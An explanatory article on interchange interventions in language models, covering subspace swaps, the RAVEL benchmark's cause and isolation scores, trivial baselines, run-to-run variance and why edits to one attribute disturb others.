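# Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone: the trade-off between cause and isolation in language model interventions

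## What does it mean to change one attribute inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. To make this prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Interpretability researchers try to explain the network's outputs in terms of these activations. One of their main tools is the intervention, in which they change some of the activations while the model runs and check whether the prediction changes.

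Many such experiments concern facts. An entity is a thing that a prompt names, such as Paris. An attribute is a fact about the entity, such as its country, and the attribute's value in this case is France. Paris also has a continent, a language and a time zone, and the model's activations for the word "Paris" can carry several of these facts at once. Researchers want to find the part of those activations that controls only one attribute. If they found that part for the continent, they could make the model place Paris in Asia and still say that its people speak French.

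### One edit, two questions

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such edits, explains the idea with two cities. Before the edit, a model given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" answers "Europe".

1. The researcher runs the model on another sentence, "Tokyo is a large city", and saves the activation at the token "Tokyo" in some chosen layer.
2. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of". At the token "Paris", in the same layer, the researcher overwrites part of the activation with the same part of the saved one.
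3. The remaining layers compute as usual from the altered activation, and the model produces its next token.

If the model now answers "Asia", the overwritten part has something to do with continents. The sentence about Tokyo does not mention Asia, so the new answer must have come from what the model computed for the word "Tokyo".

The researcher then repeats the edit with the prompt "People in Paris speak", again replacing the same part of the activation at "Paris" with the numbers from "Tokyo". This time the model's answer should stay "French". If it answers "Japanese", the overwritten part contains information about the language as well as the continent.

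The *base prompt* is the one the model is answering, and the *source prompt* is the one that supplies the new numbers. These terms follow *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023); other papers, among them *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), call the source prompt the counterfactual prompt. Here the continent is the *target* attribute, the one the researcher wants to change, and every other attribute of Paris is *off-target*. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on the base prompt with one internal feature set to the value it takes on the source prompt. Many papers call this activation patching, though *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, points out that this looser term also covers edits that zero out activations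 or add noise to them.

### Where the edit happens

Transformers, the type of network behind these models, keep one vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, and update it at every layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, a feed-forward block processes the result, and both add their output to the vector. Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues edited, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Everything the attention heads and feed-forward blocks contribute has to pass through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to search.

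The vector to change is usually the one at the last token of the entity's name. In a model of this kind, the vector at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a name that spans several tokens is complete only at its last one, such as "nna" in "Vienna", an example from Sun and colleagues. Earlier studies of how models recall facts also suggest that information about an entity gathers there. Word order helps too. In "Paris is in the continent of", the question comes after the name, so the vector at "Paris" is the same whichever attribute the sentence asks for.

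Intervening on the last entity token is a convention that does not suit every entity. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to select the tokens in Llama3-8B. For city names three tokens long, one version of this network could select different positions in the two prompts. It took the information from the last entity token in at least 95% of source prompts, but mostly wrote it into the second-to-last entity token of the base prompt. A version that had to select the same positions in both prompts mostly selected the last entity token. The selection also varied with depth. Around the middle of the model, the network selected the entity's name, while at layer 29 it often selected punctuation in prompts written as structured data. These results support the last entity token as the place to read an attribute more strongly than as the best place to write one. Huang and colleagues describe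 their restriction to this token as a simplification for setting baselines.

### The subspace swap

"Part of the activation" needs a definition. It could mean some of the 4,096 numbers, but researchers usually take a linear subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of all possible activations. The new activation is then

h_new = (I − W′W) h_base + W′W h_source

Here h_base is the vector at "Paris" and h_source the vector at "Tokyo", each with n numbers. W is a matrix whose k rows are the chosen directions. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. W′ is the transpose of W, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector by W′W keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and multiplying it by I − W′W keeps the rest. The formula therefore adds the part of the Tokyo vector inside the subspace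 to the part of the Paris vector outside it. It can also be written as h_base + W′W (h_source − h_base), which moves the Paris vector towards the Tokyo vector, but only along the chosen directions.

For example, suppose Paris is the vector (2, 1, 3), Tokyo is (1, 8, −1), and W has the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Along this direction, Paris has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and Tokyo has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7. The swap has to raise Paris's value from 2 to 7, so it adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) to Paris, which gives (5, 5, 3).

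| | Raw numbers | Along (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Along (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | Along (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (base) | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Tokyo (source) | (1, 8, −1) | 7 | 4 | −1 |
| After the swap | (5, 5, 3) | 7 | −1 | 3 |

The result matches Tokyo along the chosen direction and Paris along the two directions at right angles to it. But its first number is 5, while the first number is 2 for Paris and 1 for Tokyo, so swapping individual numbers between the two vectors could not have produced this edit.

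The size of the subspace, k, can range from 0, where nothing changes, to n, where the formula replaces the whole vector. Huang and colleagues tried values of k from 32 to 2,048, with n = 4,096. They trained the directions by gradient descent on the model's answers after the swap.

### Featurizers and the choice of coordinates

The subspace swap is one case of a more general method, which maps the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and maps the result back. The first map is called the *featurizer*, and it should be invertible so that an activation mapped there and back without a swap is unchanged. For the subspace swap, the featurizer is a rotation that takes the k rows of W to the first k coordinate axes.

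Geiger and colleagues use a network with two hidden neurons to show why coordinates matter. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. The first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. The second layer adds the two neurons' values and subtracts 1.8, and the network outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the inputs (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is −1.2 and the output is "false".

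With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing only the first input from 0 to 1 should make the output "true". Swapping the first neuron doesn't do this, because each neuron holds a blend of both inputs. The first neuron's value on the source is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still negative. Undoing the 20-degree rotation, swapping the first coordinate and then rotating again gives a total of 0.08, so the output is "true". A researcher who looked only at single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not keep its two inputs separate.

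Other featurizers fit the same procedure. The simplest uses the raw numbers as the features. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define the swap for any invertible matrix, not only rotations. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a small number of active features out of a very large set, fits less well. The one that Huang and colleagues trained turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features but can only approximately reconstruct the original numbers, so every edit introduces some error, whichever feature the researcher swaps.

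### Why the new value comes from another prompt

A researcher could also set a feature to zero or to some arbitrary value, but most conceivable values never occur, whatever text the model receives. A model's reaction to a state it never enters is poor evidence about how it normally works. In an interchange intervention, components take only values that they would "actually realize", as Mueller and colleagues put it. The swap also lets researchers make a more specific prediction. With Tokyo as the source, the answer should become "Asia", and "Africa" would count as a failure.

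This protection covers the swapped part but not the whole vector, which now mixes two prompts. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. One activation sits on the edge at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first activation and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps will leave the natural region for almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured such shifts in three common methods, including one that swaps learned subspaces. As they stress, a shift does not make a finding wrong. Swapped values lower the risk of studying a state that the model never enters, but do not eliminate it.

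### Why a new answer is not enough

Suppose the edit works and the model places Paris in Asia. This doesn't show that the edit changed only the continent, because replacing the entire vector at "Paris" with the one at "Tokyo" may produce the same answer. After that replacement, the later layers receive Tokyo's vector instead of Paris's, and the model may well give Tokyo's language and time zone too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a model's behaviour changes during training, rightly notes that replacing a whole vector shows where the model carries some information but does not identify which feature within that vector matters.

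Mueller and colleagues tested the whole-vector swap on the countries, continents and languages of cities, in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Half of their test prompts are about the attribute being changed, and half are about another attribute, which should stay the same. Averaged over layers, the swap led to the right answer in 45 to 53% of cases, about what an edit would score if it passed one half of the test and failed the other.

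A stronger effect does not show that an edit isolates an attribute. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied edits to a city's language in Llama-3.2-3B and trained a single direction in the model's final vector to produce the source's answer. On all 100 test pairs, swapping along this direction moved the output further than swapping the entire vector. The direction is part of that vector, so it cannot contain more of the fact than the whole does. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a part and the remainder add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the remainder pushes the output the other way, which can happen whether or not the part isolates the attribute.

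The edit in the Paris example has to meet two requirements. It has to *cause* a change in the target attribute, so that the model gives Tokyo's continent when asked for Paris's. It also has to *isolate* that attribute, so that the model's answers about the language, the time zone and everything else about Paris stay the same. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, since replacing the whole vector can satisfy the first and leaving the model untouched satisfies the second.

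## How are causing a change and isolating it scored?

To test an edit against both requirements, researchers need many entities, several facts about each, and prompts that each target one fact. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), by Huang and colleagues, provides all three for five types of entity, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
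|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

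Some of these attributes depend on each other more than others do. A city's country determines its continent, but not vice versa. The time zone makes the country easy to guess but doesn't strictly imply it. Latitude and longitude are both numbers, but the connection between them is much weaker. The attributes also differ in how many values they can take. Texture has two (soft and hard), continent has six, country has 158, and each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

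### Prompts, known facts and held-out data

RAVEL has two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt names an entity and leaves the model to supply one of its attributes, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts begin with a solved example, and some are formatted like a data file with one field left blank. An entity prompt names an entity but contains no question about it. Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia. The base prompt is always an attribute prompt, because the model has to answer a question. The source prompt can be either kind.

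In one example from Huang and colleagues' code repository, the base prompt is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the source prompt is a Wikipedia fragment that ends in "southern Vancouver". After the edit, the model should answer "Canada" if the edit targets the country, and still answer "Japan" if it targets any other attribute.

For each model, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate, because a wrong answer after an edit means little if the model would have given it anyway. For Llama2-7B they kept 2,800 entities, including 800 cities with 90 templates. On these, the unedited model is right 97.1% of the time for cities and between 94.3% and 96.4% for the other four entity types. They accepted a latitude or longitude within 2 of the true value and checked open-ended answers, such as verb definitions, by hand.

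They also hold out data in two ways. In the *Entity* split, they use half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, and keep the templates the same. This tests whether an edit works on cities not used to train it. In the *Context* split, they divide the templates in the same proportions and keep the entities the same. This tests whether an edit works when a familiar city appears in a new sentence.

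The Entity split is the stricter test of whether a subspace carries an attribute in general. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read attributes from the vectors in layer 7. On new sentences about familiar entities, the classifiers were at least 99% accurate for every attribute. On new entities, their accuracy was 96% for continents, 78% for countries and 18% for latitudes. With familiar entities, a classifier can memorise which vector belongs to which city, and a trained edit could in principle do the same.

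### The three formulas

Let A be the target attribute and B any off-target one. Let x_A be a base prompt that asks for A, x_B a base prompt that asks for B, and x′ a source prompt about another entity of the same type. II(x, x′) is the token that the model predicts on x after the interchange intervention has taken the feature's value from x′. P stands for the share of test pairs for which the statement in brackets is true, and m is the number of off-target attributes. Then

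Cause(A) = P[ II(x_A, x′) = the source entity's value of A ]

Iso(A) = (1/m) × the sum over every B of P[ II(x_B, x′) = the base entity's value of B ]

Disentangle(A) = ½ × [ Cause(A) + Iso(A) ]

The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

In an invented example, ten interventions each swap a subspace that is supposed to encode the continent. The only off-target attributes are language and country.

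| | Base | Source | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | Tokyo | continent | Asia | Asia | pass |
| 2 | Paris | Cairo | continent | Africa | Africa | pass |
| 3 | Tokyo | Lima | continent | South America | Asia | fail |
| 4 | Vienna | Berlin | continent | Europe | Europe | pass |
| 5 | Paris | Tokyo | language | French | French | pass |
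| 6 | Paris | Cairo | language | French | Arabic | fail |
| 7 | Tokyo | Lima | language | Japanese | Japanese | pass |
| 8 | Vienna | Berlin | language | German | German | pass |
| 9 | Paris | Tokyo | country | France | Japan | fail |
| 10 | Tokyo | Lima | country | Japan | Japan | pass |

The edit passes three of the four continent questions, so Cause is 75%. It passes three of the four language questions (75%) and one of the two country questions (50%). Iso is the average of these two percentages, 62.5%. Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, about 68.8%. Iso gives each off-target attribute the same weight, however many questions there are about it. Pooling all six off-target questions would give an Iso of 67%.

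Iso counts every change to an off-target answer as a failure, even for attributes that depend on each other, such as country and continent.

### What an edit that does nothing scores

An edit can get a Disentangle score of about 50 without separating any attribute from the others. An edit that changes no activations leaves every answer as it was, so its Iso score is close to 100, its Cause score is close to 0, and its Disentangle score is about 50. On RAVEL the Disentangle score would be slightly lower, because the unedited Llama2-7B already gets 3 to 6% of the answers wrong. An edit that made the model give the source entity's value for every attribute would also score 50, with Cause at 100 and Iso at 0.

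On the Entity split, Huang and colleagues report averages of 40.5 for replacing the whole vector, 39.5 for principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the directions along which the activations vary most, and 48.6 for a sparse autoencoder. All three are below 50, the score of a do-nothing edit. The highest average of any method they tested is 60.1, about ten points above that baseline. Their results do not include a do-nothing edit, so its score here is calculated from their definitions.

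Replacing the whole vector scores 40.5, the average of Cause and Iso. The replacement is the same whichever attribute is the target, so, averaged over attributes, Cause is roughly the share of answers that match the source entity and Iso is roughly the share that match the base entity. If every answer matched one or the other, the score would be about 50. At 40.5, the two shares add up to 81%, so about 19% of the answers match neither entity. One possible reason is that the edit replaces only the vector at the last token of a name. For a name of several tokens, the model then has the beginning of one name and the end of another.

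Sun and colleagues' network selects both the tokens and the subspace for each edit. When they removed the subspace, so that the network could only swap whole vectors, it scored 0.8 on Cause and 97.4 on Iso for cities in Llama3-8B, an average of 49.1. An edit that does nothing would score almost the same. Another version, which they trained on all five entity types and required to choose tokens by the same rule in both prompts, averaged 54.8, but it also seldom changed the target. Its Cause scores ranged from 2.0 for Nobel laureates to 21.6 for physical objects.

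An edit can also get a high Iso score without finding an isolated subspace, by leaving the model untouched whenever the question is off-target. The network that Sun and colleagues trained learned to do this. It could do so because it receives the model's activations on the base prompt, which contain information about the attribute in question. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the mention of the attribute and every later token of the base prompt from the network. A fixed subspace swap at the entity's name can't be selective in this way, because it makes the same change whichever attribute the prompt is about.

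### Opposite failures with the same average

The two trivial edits score the same because an average lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on the other, and this happens with real edits too. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that swapping it produces the source entity's answer, but it doesn't train for isolation. When Huang and colleagues used DAS to edit the definitions of verbs, it scored 12.0 on Cause and 90.3 on Iso. For past tenses, it scored 92.0 on Cause and 11.9 on Iso. The averages are nearly equal, at 51.2 and 52.0, even though the first edit rarely works and the second usually changes other attributes too.

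Two other ways of combining the scores penalise such imbalance. The minimum is the lower of the two scores. The harmonic mean is 2 × Cause × Iso / (Cause + Iso), which stays low unless both scores are high but still increases with the higher one. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores and are not published figures.

| Edit | Cause | Iso | Average | Minimum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
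| Ideal do-nothing edit | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal replacement of everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| DAS, verb definitions | 12.0 | 90.3 | 51.2 | 12.0 | 21.2 |
| DAS, past tenses | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 | 11.9 | 21.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, cities, no subspace | 0.8 | 97.4 | 49.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, cities, full method | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 80.7 |

The order of calculation also matters, because a minimum or harmonic mean is only useful here if researchers calculate it for each attribute before averaging. DAS's edits to the four verb attributes are all unbalanced. Two score above 85 on Cause and below 14 on Iso, and the other two score below 20 on Cause and above 89 on Iso. Averaging over the four attributes hides this imbalance, giving 52.3 on Cause and 51.3 on Iso. The minimum of those averages is 51.3, but taking the minimum for each attribute first and then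 averaging gives 14.3.

The choice of formula can also affect which edits appear in the results. Huang and colleagues try several subspace sizes and keep the one with the highest Disentangle score on the development data. If a small subspace changes almost nothing and a large one changes almost everything, both may score around 50, and a difference of a point or two decides which one they report. Selecting by the minimum of the cause and isolation scores would favour a size in between, if one does moderately well on both tests.

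### When two cities share a value

In row 4 of the invented example, the edit moves Berlin's continent into Vienna. The correct answer is "Europe" both before and after, so an edit that did nothing would pass. Row 8, which tests isolation, has the same problem. Vienna and Berlin share a language, so an edit that replaced everything about Vienna would still pass.

With these two rows, the do-nothing edit scores 25 on Cause and 100 on Iso, for an average of 62.5, and the invented edit averages 68.8, only about six points higher. Without them, the do-nothing edit averages 50 and the invented edit 62.5, so the gap doubles. Removing the rows also lowers the average for a perfect replacement of everything from 56.3 to 50.

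The size of the effect depends on the attribute. If researchers draw pairs at random, two objects share a texture at least half the time, because there are only two textures, and two cities share a continent at least a sixth of the time. Matches are more common if the values are unevenly distributed. With random pairs, a do-nothing edit would average at least 75 for texture and at least 58 for continent, compared with 50 for the past tense of verbs.

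Huang and colleagues' definition of RAVEL's test data does not exclude such pairs, because it does not require the two values to differ. The *Dataset Card for RAVEL* describes lists of entities and prompt templates, not pairs, and gives no exclusion rule. The code documentation explains the format of a pair but gives no rule either.

The scores, however, suggest that matching pairs are missing from the Cause test. Huang and colleagues tested a method that learns which individual neurons to swap. When it targeted the size of physical objects, it kept 98.0% of the off-target answers and produced the source object's size only 2.0% of the time. Size has four values, so at least a quarter of random pairs would match, and an edit that changes so little should have passed nearly all of those. The Cause score of 0.8 that Sun and colleagues report for cities is also too low for random pairs. For the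 gender of Nobel laureates, their training data include 854 Cause examples but 8,930 Iso examples. That difference would make sense if they dropped pairs of the same gender, since most laureates are men. It is less clear what happens to matching pairs in the Iso test.

In a related experiment, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested edits to the country and continent of 40 cities. The experiment used 1,600 (40 × 40) generated pairs for each target, so the pairs seem to include every combination, even each city with itself. The paper also plots the score of an empty intervention, which is a useful baseline.

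Their results for individual neurons show why that baseline matters. In layer 1, the country edit swapped 89% of the neurons, produced the right country 96% of the time and kept the continent only 46% of the time, for an average of 71. The continent edit swapped 12% of the neurons, kept the country 97% of the time and produced the right continent 48% of the time, for an average of 72. Both edits' scores are consistent with about 47% of the pairs sharing a continent, though that share is only inferred from the scores. If it is right, the first edit did little more than replace the city, the second did almost nothing, and an empty intervention would score about 73. On the same task, DAS averaged 94 and 96, far above that score, so matching pairs don't explain the success of the learned subspaces.

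### How much the scores vary by chance

If one edit scores two points higher than another, the difference may only reflect how much scores vary when researchers repeat the same test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this variation for the version of RAVEL in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. This version encodes the vectors of two cities as autoencoder features and trains a mask to select which features to copy from one city to the other. It then decodes the result and inserts it into the residual stream.

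Chanin ran the test five times on one autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with a different random seed each time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cause score averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019, and the isolation score averaged 0.736 with a standard deviation of 0.018. The disentangle score averaged 0.706, with a standard deviation of only 0.001.

From these figures, Chanin calculated how much the scores of two autoencoders, each run once, must differ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. If one run has standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin used a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The resulting threshold is 3.93 × s, or 0.004 for the disentangle score and 0.075 for the cause score. A gap of 0.05 between two autoencoders could therefore be due to chance if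 it is in their cause scores, but is well above the threshold for disentangle scores. These thresholds apply most directly to the autoencoder that Chanin tested. On a smaller one for the same layer, the standard deviation was 0.003 for the disentangle score and 0.008 for the cause score.

Chanin's appendix describes "disentangle" as the score for leaving the other attribute unchanged and "isolation" as the combined score, which reverses the original definitions. The mistake seems to be only in the description, because the reported numbers fit the original definitions: the disentangle score, 0.706, is the average of the other two, 0.676 and 0.736.

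The average varies much less from run to run than the cause and isolation scores do. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, not 0.001, so when one score rose, the other must have fallen by almost the same amount. This is probably because the trained mask copies more features in some runs than in others. Copying more features moves more answers towards the source city, which raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score. If so, the disentangle score is stable partly because it hardly changes when one score rises and the other falls. The minimum or the harmonic mean would change more, so either would probably need more runs to give a reliable result.

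Chanin also tested how well the scores distinguish similar autoencoders by training four variants of one design from three random seeds each. Only seven of the 34 measures, including the disentangle score, differed between variants by clearly more than chance. On the cause score alone, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.

The test does detect serious damage. When Chanin shuffled the part of an autoencoder that turns features back into activations, the disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An edit that leaves the model alone scores 0.5. The shuffled autoencoder scores far lower because every edit in this test passes through it, which destroys facts before any swap. Working autoencoders can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Chaudhary and Geiger passed city vectors from layer 1 of GPT-2 small through one public autoencoder without swapping anything, and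 the model then gave the right country only 56% of the time. When a method edits through an autoencoder, a low Iso score may therefore come from poor reconstruction as well as from entangled attributes.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check the scores from some of the other SAEBench tests against a synthetic model whose true features are known, but couldn't do this for RAVEL, which needs a real language model that answers questions about real entities. Nobody knows the true features of such a model in advance.

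## Why can a subspace that changes one attribute disturb another?

Huang and colleagues warn that a model may contain no feature that scores 100 on both Cause and Iso. A subspace swap changes nothing at right angles to the subspace, but later layers may read an off-target attribute along a direction that lies partly inside the subspace. The swap then changes that attribute too.

### Two directions in a plane

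Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. The model below is an illustration, not a description of a real network.

Suppose an activation h is a vector in a plane. Later layers get attribute A, say the continent, from the dot product a · h (the sum of the products of matching entries), and attribute B, say the language, from b · h. Both a and b have length one, and the angle between them is t, so a · b = cos t. Let d be the source activation minus the base activation, and suppose both dot products are higher by 1 for the source, so a · d = 1 and b · d = 1. A perfect edit would raise a · h by 1 and leave b · h unchanged.

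A swap along the direction a moves the base activation towards the source in that direction only. It moves the activation by a · d = 1, so it adds a to the base activation. This raises A's reading by a · a = 1 and B's reading by b · a = cos t.

To protect B, a researcher can instead swap along the direction perpendicular to b. In a plane, this transfers all of d except the part along b, which is (b · d) b = b, so the swap adds d − b. B's reading changes by b · d − b · b = 0, and A's changes by a · d − a · b = 1 − cos t. The cos t is subtracted because part of the difference in A lies along b, and a swap that protects B cannot transfer that part.

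| Angle t | Swap along a: change in A | Swap along a: change in B | Swap at right angles to b: change in A | Swap at right angles to b: change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

### From readings to scores

Cause and Iso are based on counts of answers, and an answer changes only when a reading crosses some threshold. Suppose every answer switches from the base's value to the source's once the reading has moved by 0.5. When a and b are 75 degrees apart, both swaps score 100 on both Cause and Iso, because cos 75° is only 0.26. At 30 degrees, the swap along a scores 100 on Cause and 0 on Iso, while the swap at right angles to b scores 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso.

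In a real model, the threshold would probably differ from question to question. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Cause equals the change in A, and Iso equals 1 minus the change in B. The table gives the scores at 30 degrees, including for a swap along the direction halfway between the other two.

| Edit at 30° | Change in A | Change in B | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
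| Swap along a | 1 | 0.87 | 100 | 13 | 57 |
| Swap along the halfway direction | 0.63 | 0.37 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Swap at right angles to b | 0.13 | 0 | 13 | 100 | 57 |
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Two of these swaps have the same average but fail in opposite ways, much like DAS's edits to verb definitions and past tenses. The resemblance is only suggestive, because DAS changed a different attribute in each case and other causes could produce the same pattern.

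The halfway direction also shows that a swap can score high and still disturb another attribute. If every threshold were 0.5, this swap would score 100 on both tests, but it would not isolate A in the activation, because it moves B's reading 37% of the way to the source.

### Edits that are not orthogonal swaps

Both swaps measure a difference along one direction and write it back along the same direction. Without this restriction, a linear edit can always separate the two readings in the plane, as long as a and b are different, by adding the vector v with a · v = 1 and b · v = 0. Since v is at right angles to b, its angle with a is 90° − t, and its reading along a is its length times sin t. For that reading to be 1, the length must be 1/sin t.

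In featurizer terms, this edit maps h to the coordinates a · h and b · h, swaps the first coordinate and maps the result back. The map to these coordinates is invertible, but it is a rotation only if a and b are at right angles.

The drawback is the size of the edit. At 30 degrees, v has length 2, while the source is 1.04 away from the base. The edit therefore moves the activation almost twice as far as replacing it entirely would, perhaps to a place that no text produces. From there, the model could give the right answer by a route it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such routes in four language models and found that distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign of them.

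A non-orthogonal edit can also be smaller than an orthogonal one. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing a concept from activations, gives an example with two numbers. The first number and the concept are each +1 or −1, independently of each other, and the second number is the sum of the two. An orthogonal edit erases the concept by setting the second number to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. A non-orthogonal edit erases it by replacing the second number with the first. The mean squared change is then only 1, because the edit keeps the part of the second number that comes from the first.

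Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to make a trait stronger or weaker. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered personality-like traits. Two of their directions, for coordinating with other AI systems and for seeking power, have a correlation of 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees if that number is the cosine. They tried a change of coordinates that gives each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one leaves the others fixed.

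They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat by lowering sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) while raising warmth. The unsteered model scored 85.0 on sycophancy and 61.5 on warmth. Ordinary steering on both traits gave 51.5 and 30.0, and the new coordinates gave 51.5 and 42.0. The new coordinates therefore recovered 12 of the 31.5 points of warmth that ordinary steering lost. One likely reason they didn't recover more is that changing a coordinate still moves the activation along that trait's original steering direction. The method guarantees that the traits are separate in the new coordinates, but later layers may not use those coordinates.

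Even the angle between two directions depends on the choice of coordinates. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the "causal inner product", which rescales the space using the covariance of the vectors that represent output tokens. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, under this inner product, the directions for male to female, English to French and country to capital are at right angles when the concepts can vary independently. An orthogonal swap in the rescaled space is generally a non-orthogonal edit in the original one. Two directions at right angles after rescaling are therefore good candidates for a non-orthogonal edit, but that angle isn't evidence that the ordinary orthogonal swap will work in the original space.

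### Extra dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but that alone doesn't remove the conflict. Swapping every direction at right angles to b still adds d − b, so A changes by only 1 − cos t.

A swap can change A more, while still protecting B, if its direction uses a third dimension. Suppose the base and source also differ by 1 along a third direction, which neither reading uses. At 30 degrees, the best single direction that protects B tilts partly into this third dimension, and swapping along it changes A by 0.33 instead of 0.13. If the difference in the third dimension were about 3.7, the swap could change A by the full 1. It would use a difference that later layers ignore to make a change along a direction they use. For this to work on many pairs of cities, the difference in the third dimension has to rise and fall with the difference in A, so that dimension must contain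 extra information about A.

Language models seem to have many directions that matter little for a given behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in two models by adding random directions at right angles to each vector. With ten random directions per vector, the average effect was between 0.06 and 0.16 standard deviations. Grant and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change does not affect that layer's result, however far it moves the activation h from its natural range.

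### Do angles predict side effects in real models?

Some direct evidence supports the result that B changes by cos t. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the vectors that Gemma 3 models assign to words before any layer processes them. They then moved a word along one scale and asked the model to place it on another. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across pairs of scales, the side effect grew roughly in proportion to cos t. In the smallest model, with one billion parameters, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

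Cosines between steering directions are much worse at predicting side effects for more complex behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%.

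One problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among attribute pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

The two-direction model can allow for this if the edit direction differs from the reading direction. Editing A adds v_A and changes B by b · v_A, while editing B adds v_B and changes A by a · v_B. These two changes can have opposite signs. Ong and colleagues based their forecasts on a similar distinction. They used ordinary text to estimate how a steering direction changes as it passes through several layers, then compared the result with a separate probe (a linear read-out) for each behaviour. For the strongest effects it predicted, this method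 got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) explains why a probe's direction can be a poor choice for editing the final vector, from which the model calculates the probability of each next token. In one example, Gemma-3-4B continues a text that ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the edit is meant to replace verbs such as "maintain" with "maintains". Adding the probe's direction to the final vector also made the unrelated word "to" much more likely.

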